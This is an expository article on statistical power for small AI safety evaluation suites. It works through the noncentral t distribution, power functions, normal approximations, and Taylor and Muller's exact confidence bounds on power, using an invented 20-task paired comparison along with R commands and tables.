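# Confidence bounds on the power of small AI safety evaluations, using the noncentral t distribution

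## Small evaluation suites, the t-test and power

The statistical power of an AI evaluation is the probability that it will detect a difference of a stated size between two AI systems, if that difference is real. Power matters most when the evaluation is small. A laboratory that scores two versions of a model on twenty tasks and finds no significant difference has learned something only if twenty tasks were enough to reveal a difference that matters. When scores follow a normal distribution, power can be calculated exactly using the noncentral t distribution. The calculation requires the true variation in scores from task to task, which evaluators rarely know. They estimate it, often from the same few tasks, so the resulting power is also an estimate. A confidence bound on power is an upper or lower limit, computed from the data, that holds for the true power in a stated share of repeated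 samples.

### Suites, scores and paired comparisons

An evaluation suite is the set of n tasks on which evaluators score an AI system. A task may be a programming problem, a contract to analyse, or a prompt designed to draw out dangerous advice. Each task is scored as pass (1) or fail (0), or with a grade in between. Suites are often small because good tasks are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes a move towards specialised benchmarks with expert labels, which hold tens to hundreds of examples.

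The usual way to compare two systems is to run both on the same tasks and subtract their scores task by task. This paired comparison removes much of the noise from some tasks being harder than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where both systems' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance of the estimated difference by a third. Pairing also simplifies the statistics, since two lists of scores become one list of n differences.

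The arithmetic below uses an invented example. A developer runs an old and a new version of a model on 20 safety tasks and scores each response from 0 (the model does what it should have refused to do) to 1 (it handles the request entirely safely). The developer decides beforehand that a change of 0.10 in the mean score, in either direction, would be worth detecting. The 20 paired differences have an estimated standard deviation of 0.20.

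### Two hypotheses and two errors

In a significance test, the evaluator tests a null hypothesis, here that the true mean difference Δ is zero, against an alternative, here that Δ is not zero. The evaluator computes a test statistic from the data and uses a P value to measure how surprising the result is. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the P value as the probability that the statistic would have been at least as large as its observed value if every assumption of the statistical model, including the null hypothesis, were correct. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when P is no greater than a cut-off α, the significance level, which should be fixed before anyone sees the data. The usual α is 0.05.

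Such a test can make two kinds of error. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. When the null hypothesis is true and the test's assumptions hold, this happens in a share α of repeated samples. A type II error is failing to reject the null hypothesis when the difference is real. Power is one minus the probability of a type II error. It depends on the size of the difference, because large differences are easier to detect than small ones, so a claim that a suite has 80% power is incomplete unless it gives that size.

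By convention, power of 80% is adequate. *Replication of null results* points out that a test with this power still misses a real difference of the stated size one time in five. With α = 0.05, the convention tolerates a miss rate four times the false-alarm rate. This trade-off suits a researcher who wants to avoid announcing a worthless drug. It suits a safety comparison much less well, because a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a miss puts a worse model into use.

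### "No difference found"

According to *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a P value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. With a small sample, a test may miss even a large effect because of noise. People nonetheless take null results as reassurance, and the wording of developers' safety reports encourages this. For example, OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes it as generally on par with GPT-5.2 Thinking, apart from statistically significant improvements in two categories.

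The card for GPT-5.5 Instant shows why a claim of "on par" should be reported with the test's power. OpenAI put an asterisk on every score that had changed significantly since the previous version, according to an exact McNemar test, a paired test for pass/fail results. The score for sexual content fell from 0.857 to 0.806 and has an asterisk, but the score for hateful content has none, although it fell one and a half times as far, from 0.904 to 0.827. McNemar's test depends only on the prompts where the two versions disagree, so the hateful content category must have had fewer prompts, or more disagreements that cancelled out. Either one lowers power, so the missing asterisk is no evidence that the fall was harmless.

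*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the power of a randomized trial, although the trial's units were people rather than tasks. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt laboratory work that models the making of a virus. About half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Only 5.2% of the language-model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence (P = 0.759). The investigators had planned for 90% power, assuming success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Because so few participants succeeded, they later put the power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which here means a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The trial would therefore have missed an increase of that size almost two times in three.

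One of the investigators, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Some revision was fair, because the trial had 73% power for an odds ratio of 3. Its result was therefore evidence against very large effects, but only weak evidence against a doubling.

A null result can be strong evidence when the suite would probably have detected the harm rate in question. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a suite of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output, and asks how strongly this result favors half a given harm rate over the full rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the result is 0.77 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, which is strong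 evidence for the lower rate.

### The t statistic and the estimated spread

For a single list of scores with mean X̄, the one-sample t statistic compares that mean with a hypothesised value μ₀:

t = (X̄ − μ₀) / (S / √n)

For a paired comparison the list consists of the differences D₁, …, Dₙ and the hypothesised value is zero, so that

t = D̄ / (S / √n), where S² = Σ(Dᵢ − D̄)² / (n − 1).

S is the sample's estimate of the true standard deviation σ, and S/√n is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample mean and the true mean. The divisor n − 1 is the number of degrees of freedom. The n deviations from the sample mean must add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others. The example has 19 degrees of freedom and a standard error of 0.20/√20, or 0.045.

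If σ were known and used in place of S, the ratio would follow the standard normal distribution for normal scores, and the evaluator would reject the null hypothesis when the ratio fell beyond ±1.96. Bowyer and colleagues stress that with S, this is only a large-sample approximation. In a small sample, S is sometimes far too low by chance, which makes the ratio large even when the mean difference is unremarkable. When scores are normal, Student's t distribution accounts for this exactly. Its two-sided 5% cut-off is 2.09 for 20 tasks, 2.26 for 10 and 2.78 for 5. Using 1.96 instead would give false alarms 6.5% of the time with 20 tasks and 12% of the time with 5.

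In the example, the mean difference must exceed 2.09 standard errors, or 0.094, to be significant. If it is 0.09, the result is "no significant difference", yet 0.09 is far closer to the 0.10 that the developer cared about than to zero, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.004 to 0.184. Cases like this make Greenland and colleagues wary of using power to interpret results. They show that a test can have 90% power against an alternative and fail to reject the null hypothesis even when the data are more compatible with the alternative. Power describes what a suite's design could detect, and an evaluator needs the confidence interval to interpret the result.

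### Skewed and heavy-tailed differences

The t distribution is exact only for normal scores, and skewness and kurtosis describe the most common departures from normality. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by σ³. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the right. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation, divided by σ⁴. A normal distribution has kurtosis 3, and many authors subtract 3 so that this value becomes zero. Kurtosis depends mainly on the tails, because the fourth power magnifies large deviations. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis* notes that the common description of kurtosis as "peakedness" is not strictly true.

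Three invented sets of 20 paired differences give a feel for the scale:

| Differences on 20 tasks | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks up by 0.2, 10 down by 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 unchanged, 1 up by 1, 1 down by 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 19 unchanged, 1 up by 1 | 4.1 | 18 |

The first row has the lowest kurtosis that any distribution can have. The last row is what a pass/fail suite produces when a new version fixes a single task, and its t statistic is exactly 1. The statistic would be the same if the improvement were 0.1 or 1,000 instead of 1, because the one outlying task increases the standard deviation in proportion to the mean. An evaluator who relies on t can therefore miss a very large change confined to one task in twenty.

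A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values more often than a normal one. If its fourth moment is infinite, S converges very slowly as tasks are added, and if its variance is infinite, S never converges. This cannot happen with scores between 0 and 1, but it can with completion times and costs, which have no upper limit.

### Sampling tasks or repeating runs

All of these probabilities refer to repeated samples, but it is easy to forget to specify what is repeated. An evaluator could run the same 20 tasks again and get different scores, because language models usually generate their answers partly at random, or could draw 20 new tasks of the same kind. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, names the two corresponding targets benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the suite, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set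 of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The variance of a system's mean score makes the distinction concrete. If evaluators run each of n tasks R times, then for a suite drawn from a wider population

variance = (between-task variance + run-to-run variance / R) / n.

For a fixed suite, the between-task term drops out, so more runs shrink the variance towards zero and raise the power to detect any real difference on those tasks towards 100%. For the wider population of tasks, the term remains, and more runs cannot reduce the variance below it. The same holds for paired differences, where the term reflects how much the gap between the two systems varies from task to task. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 tasks, going from one answer per task to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from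 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. By the same formula, infinitely many answers per task would lower it only to 6.6.

The benefit of repeated runs varies. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, and for the median model unlimited repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%. Treating the 495 runs as independent observations gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set. Agents on longer tasks can be less consistent. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points. The agent always passed 15, always failed one and had mixed results on 16, though the investigators had chosen a middling model to expose such variation.

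For safety, the wider population usually matters most, because users will send prompts beyond the developer's 20. The sample size n therefore counts tasks, and repeated runs of a task are averaged into one score. A weakness of this reading is that hardly anyone draws tasks at random. Zhou and colleagues used the newest problems available and concede that the population behind them is an idealisation. Tasks also come in related groups, so 20 variations on four prompts are closer to four tasks than to 20. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage.

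### How much power, and how sure?

We treat the 20 invented tasks as independent draws from a population of similar tasks. The difference worth detecting is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so the standardized difference, d, is 0.5. By Miller's large-sample formula, 80% power requires 32 tasks, and 20 tasks give 61% power. But the formula uses the normal cut-off of 1.96 and treats 0.20 as the true standard deviation, so we still need to calculate the power of the t-test that the developer will run.

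The estimated power is uncertain because it depends on σ, which is unknown. The same formula would give 80% power if σ were 0.16 and 36% if it were 0.28, and twenty tasks are too few to tell which value is closer to the truth. Even when the differences are normally distributed, S falls between 32% below σ and 31% above it in 95% of samples of that size.

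## Exact theory: power from the noncentral t distribution

Miller's large-sample formula gave a power of 61% for the 20-task suite. If the paired differences are normal, the exact power is 56.5%. Computing it requires the distribution of the t statistic when the two versions of the model differ. This is the noncentral t distribution, which extends Student's t distribution from the case where the null hypothesis is true to any true difference. The power of a test is the share of this distribution beyond the test's cut-offs.

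### Deriving the distribution

Suppose the differences D₁, …, Dₙ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation σ. The derivation in Scholz (2008), *Applications of the Noncentral t–Distribution*, divides the top and bottom of the t statistic by σ and splits the top in two. For paired differences this gives

t = √n D̄ / S = [ √n(D̄ − Δ)/σ + √n Δ/σ ] / (S/σ).

The first term on top is the error of the sample mean, measured in true standard errors. It has a standard normal distribution, so call it Z. The other term is a constant, the noncentrality parameter δ = √n Δ/σ, which equals d√n. For the bottom, let ν = n − 1 be the degrees of freedom and let V = (n − 1)S²/σ². Then S/σ = √(V/ν), and the statistic becomes

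T = (Z + δ) / √(V/ν).

V has a chi-square distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of the squares of ν independent standard normal variables. Any ratio of this form, with Z and V independent, has a noncentral t distribution by definition. Setting δ = 0 gives Student's t. For a single list of scores with true mean μ, tested against a fixed value μ₀, only δ changes, to δ = √n(μ − μ₀)/σ.

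The derivation uses the normality of the scores in three places. The mean of normal variables is exactly normal, so Z is standard normal even for a suite of two tasks. For other score distributions, Z is only approximately standard normal, and the approximation improves as n grows.

Normality also makes V a chi-square variable. With two tasks, V = (D₁ − D₂)²/(2σ²), which is the square of one standard normal variable. With n tasks, a rotation of the axes turns the n deviations from the mean into n − 1 independent normal variables.

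Finally, normality makes the sample mean D̄ independent of S. The covariance between each difference Dᵢ and D̄ is σ²/n, which is also the variance of D̄, so the deviation Dᵢ − D̄ has zero covariance with D̄. Because the deviations and D̄ are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, and S depends only on the deviations. No other distribution has this property. If one task in a suite improves greatly and the rest don't change, D̄ and S rise together, and the exact theory no longer applies.

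### Why the curve is lopsided

*Understanding the Non-Central t-Distribution*, a post in the blog series *Power Analysis*, pictures the distribution as a pile of normal curves, one for each possible value of S. When S equals σ, the statistic is normal with mean δ and standard deviation 1. Dividing by an S larger than σ squeezes that curve towards zero, while dividing by a smaller S stretches it and moves it away from zero. For a positive δ, the squeezed curves bunch up on the left and the stretched ones spread far to the right, so the pile has a long right tail. When δ = 0, every curve is centred on zero and the distribution is symmetric.

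The post's example is the mean of four numbers drawn at random between −20 and 76. Their mean and standard deviation are both about 28, so d = 1 and δ = 2. If the tester knows σ, the cut-off is about 2 and half of all samples exceed it. The t-test's cut-off for four observations is 3.18, and only 29% of the noncentral t distribution lies above that. (The numbers in the example are uniform rather than normal, so the 29% is slightly rough.)

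The mean and variance follow quickly from the independence of Z and V. The mean of T is δ times the mean of √(ν/V), and the mean of T² is (1 + δ²) times the mean of ν/V. Working these out gives the formulas listed in *Noncentral t distribution*, a reference sheet from the College of William & Mary:

E(T) = δ √(ν/2) Γ((ν − 1)/2) / Γ(ν/2), for ν > 1

Var(T) = ν(1 + δ²)/(ν − 2) − E(T)², for ν > 2

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The multiplier of δ in the first formula is above 1 (1.04 for 20 tasks and 1.25 for five), so a small suite exaggerates the standardized difference on average. In the running example, δ is 2.236, and T has a mean of 2.33, a standard deviation of 1.13 and a skewness of 0.38.

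The conditions on ν arise because S can fall very close to zero, which makes T enormous. The density shows how often this happens:

f(x) = [ν^(ν/2) e^(−δ²/2) / (√π Γ(ν/2) (ν + x²)^((ν+1)/2))] · Σ Γ((ν + i + 1)/2)/i! · (xδ√2 / √(ν + x²))ⁱ,

with the sum running over i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Far from zero the sum settles to a constant, and the density shrinks in proportion to |x| raised to the power −(ν + 1). The kth moment is therefore finite only if ν is greater than k. The t statistic needs at least three tasks to have a mean, four to have a variance, five to have a skewness and six to have a kurtosis. Power has no such condition, because it is a probability and exists for any suite with two or more tasks.

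More tasks also make the curve more symmetric. *Non-central t distribution and the power of the t test* (Cousineau and Laurencelle, 2011) tabulates the moments for δ = 5. The skewness falls from 2.84 with 5 degrees of freedom to 1.19 with 10, 0.63 with 20 and 0.27 with 50.

### The power function

Let G(x) be the probability that T is at most x, for given ν and δ, and let c be the cut-off from Student's t distribution. An evaluator who wants to detect a change in one direction only uses a one-sided test and puts the whole of α into one tail. For a positive difference,

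one-sided power = 1 − G(c), where c is the 1 − α quantile.

A two-sided test splits α between the tails:

two-sided power = 1 − G(c) + G(−c), where c is the 1 − α/2 quantile.

Wong (2010), in *A Note on Confidence Interval for the Power of the One Sample t Test*, credits the one-sided formula to Erich Lehmann's 1959 textbook on hypothesis testing. SAS's *The POWER Procedure* expresses the two-sided version through the square of the t statistic, which has a noncentral F distribution with 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality δ². This gives the same two-sided power as the noncentral t distribution.

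Power always rises with the size of the difference. The event T > c is equivalent to Z − c√(V/ν) > −δ. Nothing on the left depends on δ, so a larger δ makes the inequality easier to satisfy. One-sided power equals α when δ is zero and approaches 1 as δ grows. Two-sided power depends only on the absolute value of δ and has its minimum, α, at zero. Scholz points out that because δ grows with √n, a big enough suite will detect any difference, however trivial.

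For the developer's 20 safety tasks, δ = 0.5 × √20 = 2.236 and the two-sided 5% cut-off is 2.093. Once S is fixed, the chance of a significant improvement is an ordinary normal probability, because the mean difference only has to exceed 2.093 S/√20. With σ = 0.20 and a true difference of 0.10, three possible values of S give:

| S in the sample | Mean difference needed | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
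| 0.16 | 0.075 | 71% |
| 0.20 | 0.094 | 56% |
| 0.24 | 0.112 | 39% |

S falls outside the range from 0.16 to 0.24 in about one sample in five. The power is the average of such chances over all the values that S can take, weighted by how often each occurs. Witkovský (2013), in *A Note on Computing Extreme Tail Probabilities of the Noncentral T Distribution*, writes the distribution function as an average of this kind. In terms of power it reads

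1 − G(c) = ∫ Φ(δ − c√(v/ν)) f(v) dv,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, f is the chi-square density and v runs from zero to infinity. For the example the integral comes to 0.565. The developer's suite would miss a real change of 0.10 in more than four attempts out of ten.

In the formula for two-sided power, the term G(−c) is the probability that the test is significant in the wrong direction, so that a real improvement looks like a deterioration. In the example, this term adds about 2 in 100,000 to the power. With five tasks and the same d, the power is 14.0%, and about one significant result in 70 has the wrong sign.

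A developer who cares only about deterioration could use a one-sided test. The cut-off drops to 1.729 and the power rises to 69.5% with no extra tasks. However, this test cannot detect an improvement, and the developer has to choose it before seeing any scores, because picking the direction afterwards would double the false-alarm rate.

Gil, Segura and Temme (2023), in *New asymptotic representations of the noncentral t-distribution*, observe that G(x) is close to one half when x = δ. Power is therefore about 50% when δ equals the cut-off. For the 20 tasks, this occurs at a true difference of 0.094, which is also the smallest mean difference that would be significant if S were 0.20. So when an evaluation report gives a threshold above which a difference "would have been significant", a true difference equal to that threshold had only about a 50% chance of being detected.

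### Two separate groups of tasks

Sometimes two systems face different tasks, for instance because the old version is no longer available when a new suite is written. The test is then the two-group t-test, which compares the two mean scores using a pooled estimate of the standard deviation. SAS's *Introduction to Power and Sample Size Analysis* gives a general recipe for such cases. The noncentrality parameter usually has the same form as the test statistic, with the supposed true values in place of the estimates. With n₁ and n₂ tasks in the groups, that means

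δ = (Δ/σ) √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)), with ν = n₁ + n₂ − 2.

σ is the standard deviation of the scores within a group, and the theory is exact only if σ is the same in both groups. The power functions do not change.

Cousineau and Laurencelle work through an example with 64 observations in each group and means half a standard deviation apart. This gives a δ of 2.828 with 126 degrees of freedom, and a power of 80.1%. They report the effect size as 0.354 because they divide 0.5 by √2 to make the formula match the one-sample case. Other authors report 0.5. An evaluator who entered 0.354 into software that uses the undivided effect size would get a power of about 51% for the same study.

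The two-group formula also shows how much power is lost without pairing. Suppose each version's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two versions' scores correlate at 0.5 across tasks. The paired differences then also have a standard deviation of 0.20, and 20 shared tasks give 56.5% power to detect a change of 0.10. Two separate sets of 20 tasks, 40 tasks in total, give only 33.8%. For 80% power, the developer would need 34 shared tasks or 128 tasks in two separate sets.

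### How far off is the normal approximation?

The large-sample formula replaces the noncentral t by a normal distribution with mean δ and standard deviation 1, and the t cut-off by 1.96. For d = 0.5 and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the results compare as follows:

| Tasks | δ | t cut-off | Power, normal formula | Power, noncentral t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.118 | 2.776 | 20.1% | 14.0% |
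| 10 | 1.581 | 2.262 | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 20 | 2.236 | 2.093 | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| 50 | 3.536 | 2.010 | 94.2% | 93.4% |

The normal formula overstates the power in every row, mostly because its cut-off is too low. With the correct cut-off of 2.093, the normal curve would give a power of 55.7% for 20 tasks, 0.8 points below the exact value. This gap arises because the noncentral t is skewed to the right.

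The normal formula gives 31.4 tasks for 80% power, which rounds up to 32. The t-test has 78.2% power with 32 tasks and 79.5% with 33, and it first passes 80% with 34. No simple formula gives the exact number, because δ, the degrees of freedom and the cut-off all depend on n. Scholz starts from the normal answer and raises n until the exact power is high enough. For a one-sided 5% test with 90% power, this search starts at 35 and ends at 36 when d = 0.5, and starts at 215 and ends at 216 when d = 0.2.

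The shortfall is therefore nearly constant, at about half the square of the normal cut-off. That is 1.9 tasks for a two-sided 5% test and 1.4 for a one-sided one. Adding 1.9 to 31.4 gives 33.3, which rounds up to the correct 34. The same correction fits the total for a two-group test. On the SAS forum, the user saszyc asked why SAS always gave larger sample sizes than the textbook formula, citing a total of 62.5 from SAS and 60.5 from the formula.

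Two extra tasks matter a good deal when the difference is large and the required suite is therefore small, though they hardly matter in a suite of 200. For d = 1, the normal formula gives eight tasks for 80% power, but eight tasks give about 68%, and the developer needs ten.

Better approximations exist for anyone without suitable software. Cousineau and Laurencelle compare three of them with the exact answer. For a one-sided test on ten scores with δ = 2, the exact power is 58.0% and the normal formula gives 63.9%. An ordinary t distribution shifted by δ gives 56.5%, because it ignores the lean. The most accurate of the three, at 57.9%, goes back to W. J. Jennett and B. L. Welch in 1939. It rests on the rewritten inequality from the power function, Z − c√(V/ν) > −δ. Z is normal and √(V/ν) is nearly so even for modest ν, so their combination is nearly normal too. A simplified version is

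power ≈ Φ( [δ − c(1 − 1/(4ν))] / √(1 + c²/(2ν)) ).

For the 20 tasks, this gives 0.564. Cousineau and Laurencelle recommend their own version of the method for 8 or more degrees of freedom (nine or more paired tasks). With only two or three observations, Wong's more elaborate approximation is still very close to the exact curve, while a simpler one based on the likelihood ratio alone is visibly wrong.

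### From printed tables to software

Witkovský credits the noncentral t distribution to Ronald Fisher, who derived it in 1931 in the introduction to a volume of mathematical tables. Jerzy Neyman and B. Tokarska applied it to power in 1936, in a paper on errors of the second kind in testing Student's hypothesis. N. L. Johnson and Welch surveyed its applications in 1940. George Resnikoff and Gerald Lieberman published a book of tables in 1957, and Mary Croarkin of the US National Bureau of Standards published graphs for finding the power of the t-test in 1962.

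Much of the early interest came from factory inspection, where inspectors had to decide how many items to measure before accepting a batch. Scholz gives an example that bears on the choice between graded and pass/fail scores. An inspector wants at most a 5% risk of rejecting a batch with 1% defective items and at most a 10% risk of accepting one with 5% defective. If the measurements are normal, measuring 55 items is enough, but 132 are needed if the inspector only records whether each item passes. The smaller sample size depends heavily on normality, because the inspector infers the share of rare defects from the mean and spread of all the measurements.

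Computers replaced the tables, but they still need some method of approximation, because G has no closed form. Most programs add up a series that William Guenther published in 1978 for users of desk calculators. For positive x,

G(x) = Φ(−δ) + ½ Σ [ Pᵢ I(i + ½, ν/2) + (δ/√2) Qᵢ I(i + 1, ν/2) ].

Here I(a, b) is the incomplete beta function evaluated at x²/(ν + x²), which standard statistics libraries include. The weights are Pᵢ = e^(−δ²/2)(δ²/2)ⁱ/i! and Qᵢ = e^(−δ²/2)(δ²/2)ⁱ/Γ(i + 3/2). The Pᵢ are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean δ²/2, so the number of terms needed grows with δ². In the running example, δ²/2 = 2.5, and about 20 terms give the answer to twelve decimal places.

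Russell Lenth published an algorithm based on the series in 1989, and the statistical language R still uses it. R's source code (R Core Team, 1998) sums at most 1,000 terms and stops earlier if the error bound falls below 10⁻¹². An evaluator can reproduce the example with the command `1 - pt(qt(0.975, 19), 19, 0.5*sqrt(20))`, which returns 0.5645.

When δ exceeds 37.62 or the degrees of freedom exceed 400,000, R switches to the simplified normal approximation given above. Witkovský found that this approximation can be inaccurate when there are few degrees of freedom. In one test with 10 degrees of freedom and δ = 200, R returned 0.0546, but the correct value was 0.0589. Wong noticed a jump in R's power curve for two observations at the 1% level. The switch probably causes this jump, because the plotted effect sizes run to 50 standard deviations, which takes δ well past 37.62.

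Other programs also had problems in Witkovský's 2013 comparison. SAS, which integrates the average over the chi-square distribution directly, returned no answer in some extreme cases. MATLAB gave 4.5 × 10⁻⁴³ for a probability of 2.6 × 10⁻²¹, and the Boost library for C++ once returned a negative probability. R Documentation's *Non-central t Probability Distribution* warns that R's code is meant for moderate values of δ and loses accuracy in the tails for large ones. Gil and colleagues derived new expansions for large δ and large ν, partly because the function inside the integral can rise so steeply that standard numerical integration treats it as a jump.

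None of these failures affects the power of a small evaluation. With d = 0.5, a suite would need more than 5,600 tasks before δ passed 37.62, and its power would be practically 100% long before that. The errors that Witkovský found in MATLAB and Boost are also far too small to show in a power calculation. For 20 tasks, any of these programs computes the power more accurately than anyone could need, provided the evaluator enters the right σ. If σ is an estimate, the computed power "becomes a random variable", as Taylor and Muller write in *Computing Confidence Bounds for Power and Sample Size of the General Linear Univariate Model*.

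## Exact theory: confidence bounds on power for a chosen difference

The power of 56.5% for the developer's 20 tasks treats the estimate S = 0.20 as though it were σ. In 1995 Taylor and Muller derived exact confidence limits for power that allow for the error in S. Their method treats Δ as a fixed number that the evaluator chooses for practical reasons, like the developer's 0.10, and only σ comes from data. The observed mean difference plays no part. (Limits that estimate the difference as well need another argument, and are much more controversial.)

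Taylor and Muller had null results in mind. Regulators such as the US Environmental Protection Agency often have to use studies that found no harm to decide whether a compound is safe. In 1992, Muller and Vernon Benignus had recommended that anyone who claims to have found no effect should support the claim with a power analysis of the completed study.

### From the spread of the scores to the power

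The derivation starts from the chi-square variable V = (n − 1)S²/σ², which already appeared in the denominator of the noncentral t. Let δ̂ = √n Δ/S be the noncentrality parameter that the evaluator computes, with S in place of σ. The true value is δ = √n Δ/σ, so the ratio of the two is S/σ, which equals √(V/ν). Hence

δ = δ̂ √(V/ν).

Nobody can observe V, since it contains σ, but for normal scores its distribution depends only on the degrees of freedom. Write χ²(p) for the value that V stays below in a share p of samples. Then in 95% of samples

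δ̂ √(χ²(0.025)/ν) < δ < δ̂ √(χ²(0.975)/ν).

Power always rises with δ, so computing power at the lower and upper limits for δ gives the lower and upper limits for power.

With 19 degrees of freedom, χ²(0.025) is 8.91 and χ²(0.975) is 32.85. Dividing each by 19 and taking the square root gives 0.685 and 1.315. Multiplying the developer's δ̂ of 2.236 by these factors gives an interval from 1.53 to 2.94. The corresponding interval around the estimated power of 56.5% is about 31% to 80%. The R command `1 - pt(qt(0.975, 19), 19, 0.5*sqrt(20)*sqrt(qchisq(c(0.025, 0.975), 19)/19))` returns both power limits.

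Wong derives the same limits from the textbook confidence interval for σ², which runs from νS²/χ²(0.975) to νS²/χ²(0.025). He puts the two ends of this interval into the noncentral t formula for the power of a one-sided test. In the example, the interval for σ runs from 0.152 to 0.292, and the larger value gives the lower limit on power.

Suppose that σ is 0.20, so the true power is 56.5%. In 2.5% of samples, S falls below 0.137, which makes the suite look more precise than it is and puts the lower limit above 56.5%. In another 2.5%, S exceeds 0.263 and the upper limit is below 56.5%. These percentages are the same for any σ, Δ and α, and they are as accurate for five tasks as for 500. However, they depend on V having a chi-square distribution, an assumption that is sensitive to the kurtosis of the scores.

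Taylor and Muller state their result for the general linear model, which includes t-tests, analysis of variance and ordinary regression. Their formulas use the noncentral F distribution and therefore δ², so the factor χ²/ν appears without the square root. They advise caution about assuming equal variances in two-group tests, because many things can make the variances unequal, and in 1995 statisticians had paid far less attention to how this affects power than to how it affects data analysis.

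### A trial that stopped early

Their own example is a clinical trial in which Falk and colleagues gave 12 patients with failing kidneys corticosteroids and another 12 corticosteroids plus the drug cyclophosphamide. Falk and colleagues measured recovery by the increase in the reciprocal of the blood creatinine level. They defined a worthwhile benefit as an increase of 0.50 dL/mg, a doubling. With a variance estimate of 0.068 and a significance level of 0.01, they calculated a power of 96.0%. They used this figure to justify stopping the trial early and to argue that the added drug probably had little value.

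The estimate has 22 degrees of freedom, and the exact 95% interval for power runs from 68.8% to 99.9%. The trial had a 4% chance of missing a doubling if power equals the point estimate, but a 31% chance if it equals the lower limit. Taylor and Muller calculate that 18 patients per group instead of 12 would have raised the lower limit to 90%. The extra patients would have made the argument for stopping much safer, even though the estimated power was already high enough to make them seem pointless.

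The upper limit of 99.9% is almost uninformative, because power can't exceed 1 and the upper limit for a well-powered study is always close to that. For this reason Taylor and Muller recommend one-sided intervals, which put the whole 5% risk of error on the lower limit. People usually want to claim that power is at least some value, and the one-sided 95% interval for the kidney trial starts at 75.0%.

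For the 20 safety tasks, the one-sided 95% lower bound on power is about 34%. The developer who found no significant difference can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the suite had at least a one-in-three chance of detecting a change of 0.10. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 76%, so a critic of the evaluation can say with the same confidence that the suite's power was below the conventional 80%. Together, the two bounds form a 90% confidence interval, which is wide because there are only 20 tasks.

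### One band for every difference

People may disagree about what difference is worth detecting. A developer might choose 0.10 and an outside auditor 0.05. Repeating the calculation for every Δ gives an upper and a lower curve around the power curve. Such a band would normally need widening, because 95% intervals at many points usually leave more than a 5% chance that at least one misses the true power.

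Taylor and Muller show that this band needs no widening. All of its intervals depend on the data through the single number S. If V falls between its two chi-square limits, the intervals for all values of Δ are correct together, and if it falls outside, they all fail together. For the 20 tasks with S = 0.20, the band includes these values:

| Difference | Lower limit | Estimated power | Upper limit |
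|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 19% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 56% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 59% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.20 | 83% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The auditor and the developer can therefore use different rows of the same table, and even choose their rows after seeing the scores, without weakening the guarantee.

The band also shows how large a difference must be to reach a given power. The estimated power reaches 80% at a difference of 0.13, which an evaluator would usually report as the smallest difference the suite could reliably detect. The lower limit reaches 80% only at 0.19. With twenty tasks and S = 0.20, an evaluator can therefore claim that the suite would probably have detected a change of 0.19, but cannot claim this for a change of 0.13.

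### The study that supplies σ

Taylor and Muller distinguish the estimation study, which supplies the estimate S of σ, from the target study, whose power the evaluator wants to know. After a null result, they are usually the same study. In planning, the estimation study is a pilot or an earlier evaluation, so the chi-square limits use its degrees of freedom, while the t cut-off and the √n in δ̂ come from the target study.

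Suppose the developer responds to the 56.5% by planning a new suite of 34 tasks, which would have 80% power if σ were 0.20. The target study has 33 degrees of freedom, but the estimate of σ still has 19. The 95% interval for the new suite's power runs from 49% to 96%. Adding target tasks raises both ends of the interval but doesn't make the estimate of σ more precise.

Jiroutek and Muller (2004), in *Accounting for Alignment, Uncertainty and Bias in Choosing a Sample Size*, say the size of the first study matters more than the size of the second. Their example compares how fast radiologists read mammograms on film and on a screen. If the first study's variance estimate were the true variance, 35 readers would give the second study 90% power. But with 8 degrees of freedom for that estimate, as in their illustration, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for power is about 40%. They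 believe this uncertainty explains an important share of failed replications, though they don't count such failures.

The following table shows the effect for the safety suite. S is 0.20 and Δ is 0.10 in every row, and only the number of tasks used to compute S changes. The last column gives the target study size needed for 80% power with 97.5% confidence.

| Tasks in the estimation study | 95% interval for the power of 20 tasks | Target tasks needed |
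|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% to 94% | 262 |
| 10 | 21% to 87% | 107 |
| 20 | 31% to 80% | 69 |
| 50 | 40% to 72% | 51 |
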